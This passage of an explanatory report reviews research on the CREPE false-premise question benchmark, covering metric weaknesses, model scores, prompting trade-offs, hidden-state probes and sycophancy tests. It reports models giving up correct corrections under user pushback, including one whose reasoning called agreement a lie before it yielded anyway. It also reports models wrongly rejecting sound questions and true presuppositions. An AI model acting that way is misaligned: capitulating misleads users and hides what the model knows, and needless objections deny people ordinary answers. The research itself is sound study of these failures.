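The main-track models scored below the copied comment, but they were at a disadvantage because they never saw it. The comparison also shows how little unigram F1 measures. The average comment in the test set has about 92 words and the average reference correction about 17, so even a comment containing every word of the reference would score only about 0.31. The copied comments contained the information from which the annotators wrote the references, but they scored 0.27, close to that maximum, because they were long. Overlap scores can also be too generous. Krishna and colleagues found that repeating the question several times could beat real answering systems on ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording.

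### Fluent and wrong

The models wrote almost perfect English, which raters scored between 2.8 and 3.0 for fluency. The human references scored in the same range, so fluency did not show whether a correction was right. Raters also scored the presuppositions the models identified, giving 1 point to those that were in the question but true and 3 to those that were in the question and false. The models averaged 1.8 to 2.0. Yu and colleagues estimate that about half of the presuppositions the models called false were actually true.

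The models did worst at writing corrections. A correct but bare denial earned 1 point, and a wrong or invented correction earned 0, so an average of 0.6 means that at least about four in ten main-track corrections earned nothing. The raters agreed on only 63% of their comparisons between corrections, so a difference such as 0.6 versus 0.8 means little. The gap between 0.6 and the annotators' 2.7 is far too large to be explained by rater disagreement.

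Much of the pattern in the table arises because the unified model usually wrote "It is not the case that" and repeated the presupposition, even when it wasn't required to begin a correction that way. Its consistency scores were high because the presupposition and the correction plainly contradicted each other. For the question about the moon, the correction was right but gave no explanation. The output could also be fluent and consistent but useless to the person who asked. For a question about why courts hand down 150-year sentences instead of life, the unified model, when given the comment, first wrote that criminals sentenced to life in prison should be sentenced to life in prison, and then denied it.

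With the comment available, human raters gave the dedicated model's corrections 1.9 and the unified model's 0.8, but the SentBERT scores were nearly the same, at 75.2 and 74.2. SentBERT uses the model that Reimers and Gurevych presented in *Sentence-BERT* (2019). Yu and colleagues think that it gives higher scores to sentences that follow from one another.

Later work on negation suggests a further reason. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an experiment in which Sentence-BERT and similar measures gave high similarity scores to sentences and their negations. The problem persisted in newer models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models scored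 the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

This is a serious flaw in a measure of corrections, because a correction often differs from the mistake by little more than a "not". One user asked why scientists in the 1970s expected a new ice age soon. The commenter replied that they hadn't, and that papers about warming had far outnumbered papers about cooling. The unified main-track model wrote that scientists had expected a new ice age, then repeated that sentence as its correction. A measure that barely registers negation can still give this repeated sentence a high score.

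### Six answers from GPT-3

Yu and colleagues ran only a small case study on one of the much larger language models that existed in 2022. They gave the Newton question to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and printed all six answers. One came from a setting that always picks the most likely next word, and five from a setting that allows some randomness. For three of those five, they added a hint to the question, such as "Or did I misunderstand anything?"

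None of the six answers identified the false assumption that both forces act on the same object. Two explained motion by a delay between action and reaction, which doesn't exist. Another said that a wall pushes back with an equal force, then that the wall's force is much smaller. The best one correctly described object A pushing on object B and B pushing back on A, which is almost the whole correction, but it didn't say that this is why the forces don't cancel. The hints didn't help, and after one of them GPT-3 replied that the user hadn't missed anything.

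Six answers to one question reveal little about how a model handles other questions. The comparison with T5 is also uneven because the T5 models had trained on CREPE's corrections and received only false-premise questions, whereas GPT-3 received no examples and no instruction to look for a false presupposition. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting might have improved GPT-3's answers.

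For the published version, Yu and colleagues added a question about how flavoured seltzer can have 0 calories per serving but 10 per bottle. The user assumed zero per serving must mean zero in total, but US labels can round anything under 5 calories down to 0. GPT-3 and the March 2023 ChatGPT answered only that a bottle contains several servings. In May 2023, ChatGPT's answer explained the rounding, and Yu and colleagues marked it correct. They thought ChatGPT was better than GPT-3 at pointing out false presuppositions, but left a systematic test to future work.

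## How do newer language models do on CREPE?

Some studies since 2022 have a language model grade complete answers, and others look for signs of a false presupposition inside the model being tested, so their numbers aren't comparable with the macro-F1 scores of the first models. The better recent models usually correct a false presupposition when simply asked the question. Telling them to look for mistakes can produce more corrections, but it also makes them reject questions without false presuppositions. Most of them also give up a correct answer if the user argues for long enough.

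### Answering without special instructions

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported how five models answered CREPE's test questions. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, also graded the answers on the 1-to-5 scale described earlier. For false-premise questions, it had access to CREPE's presupposition and correction. It gave a 4 to a correction with only minor omissions, a 3 to a reply that only expressed doubt or told the user to check, and a 2 to a vague or wrong correction.

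| Model | False-premise questions fully corrected (score 5) | False presupposition missed or reinforced (score 1) | Sound questions answered normally (score 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 26% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42% | 48% | 97% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 29% | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 65% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 69% | 97% |

Gemini is a large commercial model, and the other four are small enough to run on a single graphics card. All five almost always answered sound questions normally, so they differed mainly in how often they detected a false presupposition.

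Neither web search nor retrieved passages helped Gemini. It fully corrected 70% of false-premise questions with or without web search, and missed 25% with it. When Wang and colleagues instead gave it the four most relevant passages from a document collection, full corrections fell to 51%. The passages may have lowered the rate because they covered the question's topic but not the misconception, which made Gemini more likely to answer the question as asked. Wikipedia passages had also made no measurable difference to the 2022 classifier.

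Gemini may have graded its own replies too leniently. To check its grading, three graduate students scored a sample of replies from CREPE and two other datasets. Gemini's scores were usually at least as close to the average of two students' scores as the third student's were. That supports the grading in general but doesn't test whether Gemini grades its own replies more leniently than others. Some of the 26% may also be reasonable replies to questions with debatable labels.

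### The cost of looking for mistakes

Wang and colleagues also tried several methods designed to catch false presuppositions. In the most aggressive, they first ask the model whether the question contains a false assumption. If it answers yes, they tell it that the question contains at least one and ask it to explain what is wrong. With web search, this method raised Gemini's full corrections to 83%, but Gemini treated only 21% of sound questions normally. The second step makes this worse, because after a mistaken "yes" the model is asked to explain an error that doesn't exist.

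How much this matters depends on how common false-premise questions are. If p is their share, the average score over all questions is

overall score = p × (mean on false-premise questions) + (1 − p) × (mean on sound questions)

The table shows this formula's results for Gemini, using means calculated from the published percentages. The 13% column uses the estimated share for chatbot questions, and the 25% column uses CREPE's share.

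| Method | Mean, false-premise | Mean, sound | Overall at 13% | Overall at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 3.86 | 5.00 | 4.85 | 4.72 |
| List presuppositions and check each | 3.89 | 4.83 | 4.71 | 4.60 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question, with web search | 4.38 | 4.65 | 4.61 | 4.58 |
| General instruction to point out errors first | 3.38 | 4.69 | 4.52 | 4.36 |
| Two-step hunt for false assumptions, with web search | 4.46 | 2.33 | 2.61 | 2.86 |

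Direct answering performs best at both shares of false-premise questions. The two-step method would perform better only if more than about 82% of questions had false premises.

These averages give a point lost on a false-premise question the same weight as a point lost on a sound one. False-premise questions could reasonably count for more, since confirming a dangerous medical belief may do more harm than an unnecessary correction. But the two-step method gains only 0.60 points on false-premise questions and loses 2.67 on sound ones. If 13% of questions have false premises, a point on those would have to count about 30 times as much as a point on sound ones for the method to break even.

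The tuned prompt is much easier to justify. Wang and colleagues produced it with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt using a language model's comments on the answers the prompt produces. When they tuned on both kinds of question and allowed web search, Gemini fully corrected 83% of false-premise questions and answered 86% of sound ones normally. With false premises in 13% of questions, this prompt would break even if a point on a false-premise question counted between four and five times as much as a point on a sound one. With false premises in 25% of questions, counting double would be enough. But Gemini was the judge in both the tuning and the final test, so the prompt may partly suit how Gemini grades answers.

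A general instruction to identify errors before answering cut Gemini's rate of full corrections from 70% to 56%. Training on CREPE also made results worse. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on CREPE's training questions, it fully corrected 13% of the false-premise test questions, down from 20%.

Wang and colleagues blame the trade-off on weak fact-checking. They gave models presuppositions from two other datasets and asked whether each was true. The models didn't have to find the presuppositions themselves, so any errors came from the checking. On one dataset, built from a database of simple facts, Gemini with web search rejected 94% of the false presuppositions and accepted 76% of the true ones. On the other, about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

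CREPE doesn't include presuppositions for sound questions, so the same test would need more annotation. The results on whole answers suggest that the problem is less widespread on CREPE. When the models listed a question's presuppositions and checked them without documents, Gemini still answered 93% of sound questions normally, while Llama 3 8B did so for 25%.

### Signals inside the model

A model that misses a false presupposition might still contain information about it. In July 2026, Wagner looked for such information in five models, using 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 without, all from CREPE's test set. The models were small by current standards, with between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

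When a language model reads a question, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns one of these lists into a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Wagner trained the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half. In a simpler version, w is the average hidden state for one kind of question minus the average for the other.

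The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the five models, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe trained on a different dataset | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
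| Difference of averages, calculated on CREPE | 0.74–0.78 |

The models were about as confident when answering false-premise questions as when answering sound ones. Asking them directly about the premise helped a little, although Qwen2.5-3B classified nearly every question as sound.

Wagner concludes that the hidden states contain information about false presuppositions that the models' outputs don't reveal. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on several hundred CREPE labels while the models answered the question about premises without any examples. A fairer comparison uses the probe trained on SelfAware, a dataset that includes questions about philosophy and matters of taste. It scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, which for four of the five models is within 0.03 of the score from asking about the premise. Much of the probes' advantage may therefore come from learning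 what CREPE's annotators tended to mark as false.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a similarly modest overlap between different kinds of unanswerable question in an earlier study, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They started with questions whose accompanying passage may not contain the answer, including those in SQuAD 2.0. At many places in the model, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, which gave them a set of candidate directions. They added each direction to the model's hidden states as it ran and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they measured how far its hidden state pointed in that direction and compared the result with a threshold.

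On CREPE, the directions reached F1 scores of 36 to 46 with their original thresholds. After Lavi and colleagues reset the thresholds using labelled CREPE questions, the scores rose to 59 to 62. The same adjustment gave scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware. The lower scores on CREPE make sense, because a passage that lacks an answer is a different problem from a question that assumes something false.

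### Using a probe to decide when to object

Wagner then tested whether a probe could make corrections more selective, using 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. The prompt instructed the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. With this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74% of the false-premise questions and 57% of the sound ones. Some of its corrections were themselves false, such as the statement that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% and 78% respectively, so its objections did not help distinguish false-premise questions from sound ones.

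Wagner's system then used the prompt only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious. Llama objected to 42% of false-premise questions and 14% of sound ones. When the system used the prompt for a random 35% instead, Llama objected to 26% of false-premise questions and 20% of sound ones, so the improvement didn't come just from objecting less often.

The published rates don't support Wagner's claim that the probe roughly tripled the precision of the objections, meaning the share made to questions that did have a false premise. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, that share rose from 56% to 75%. It would be lower in realistic use, because sound questions are more common. If 25% of questions had false premises, as in CREPE, it would be about 50% with the probe, and at the chatbot estimate of 13% it would be about 31%.

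A model can also object to a question but misidentify the mistake in it. Wagner compared the models' objections with CREPE's corrections, using software that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Only 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false-premise questions passed this test, although the software probably rejected some correct ones that were worded differently.

Without the special prompt, neither model explicitly objected to any false premise. This is compatible with the higher figures from Wang and colleagues, because Wagner asked for an answer "in a few words" and cut replies off after 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for a correction.

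### Keeping to a correction

In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) used 200 false-premise questions from CREPE to test whether models maintain a correction when the user disputes it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The researchers followed each question with four prewritten messages in which the user expressed doubt, repeated the false claim more confidently, offered an anecdote and finally expressed disbelief. Of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1 maintained its correction longest, for an average of 3.2 of the five turns, compared with 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

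Hong and colleagues also tested whether models missed false presuppositions because they lacked the relevant knowledge. They showed each model the presuppositions it had failed to point out and asked whether they were true or false. Depending on the model, 51–75% of the answers were correct, which Hong and colleagues took as evidence of sycophancy. But every presupposition in this check was false, so a model that habitually answers "false" would do well even without the relevant knowledge. Wang and colleagues later found that many models also reject most true presuppositions.

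*SPINE*, from September 2026, describes a harder test in which a language model plays the mistaken user. This simulated user reads each reply and writes a new challenge, choosing from 24 tactics such as appeals to emotion or to what everyone knows. It is not allowed to concede. The conversation ends after 25 turns or when the tested model collapses, meaning it states the false presupposition as a general truth. A first reply that never gives the correct position also counts as a collapse.

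| Model | No correct position in first reply | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The first column contains the best results reported on CREPE's false-premise questions. Before any pushback, these models gave the correct position at least 92% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable with Gemini 3 Flash's 26% miss rate, because the judge and grading rules differ and *SPINE* covers only 100 CREPE questions. *SPINE* also contains no sound questions from CREPE, so the models may have scored well partly by correcting people too readily. There seem to be no published CREPE results for the stronger models released later in 2026.

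The collapse rates depend heavily on the simulated user. DeepSeek collapsed within five turns in 20% of conversations using the fixed messages from Hong and colleagues, compared with 50% against the adaptive user. Few real users would argue the same point 24 times without conceding anything, so the five-turn figures are probably more relevant to ordinary use.

In many collapses, the correct fact was still in the model's reasoning trace, the text it generated before replying. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then gave in on turn 12. In its trace, it wrote that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. The trace contained the correct fact in 83% of DeepSeek's collapses. Among the collapses where Gemini and Claude produced a trace,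 the figure was 83% for Gemini and 50% for Claude.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the replies, and was also one of the models tested, so its own score may be biased. A human labelled 50 turns from the CREPE conversations and agreed with its verdicts on 86% of them.

*FIGS* (2026), which describes another sycophancy test, raises a broader objection to the five-turn benchmark. The user never gives a valid reason to change position, so a stubborn model and a well-reasoned one get the same score. The objection also applies to *SPINE*, whose simulated user is always supposed to be wrong. Some of CREPE's corrections are doubtful, such as the one based on a single person's glucose readings. On a question like that, a model would lose marks for agreeing with a user who was right.

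### Could the models have seen the answers?

CREPE's questions and top comments were on Reddit by the end of 2019, and the labels and written corrections have been public since November 2022. A newer model may therefore have trained on the threads, the dataset or both. None of these studies tests whether that happened, so what follows is inference.

A model that had memorised a Reddit thread would have an advantage on CREPE that it wouldn't have on a new question. It might repeat the reply that the annotators used to write the correction, even where the commenter was wrong. The advantage would probably be greatest for large models, which tend to memorise more of their training text, so memorisation could explain part of the gap between Gemini and the small models.

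Small models score low on CREPE even though its threads are on the public web. Qwen2.5-7B came out in 2024, long after the threads appeared, and still missed 65% of the false presuppositions. It's unclear whether the threads' availability helped the larger commercial models, because their training data is secret.

Web search could also expose a model to the original Reddit threads during the test. CREPE's main track bans Reddit and Quora as sources, but Wang and colleagues don't mention blocking either site when Gemini searched the web. If Gemini did find the threads, they made little difference to its score, which was almost the same with and without search. To measure the effect of training data, researchers could label ELI5 questions posted after a model's training ended and compare its scores on those questions with its scores on CREPE.
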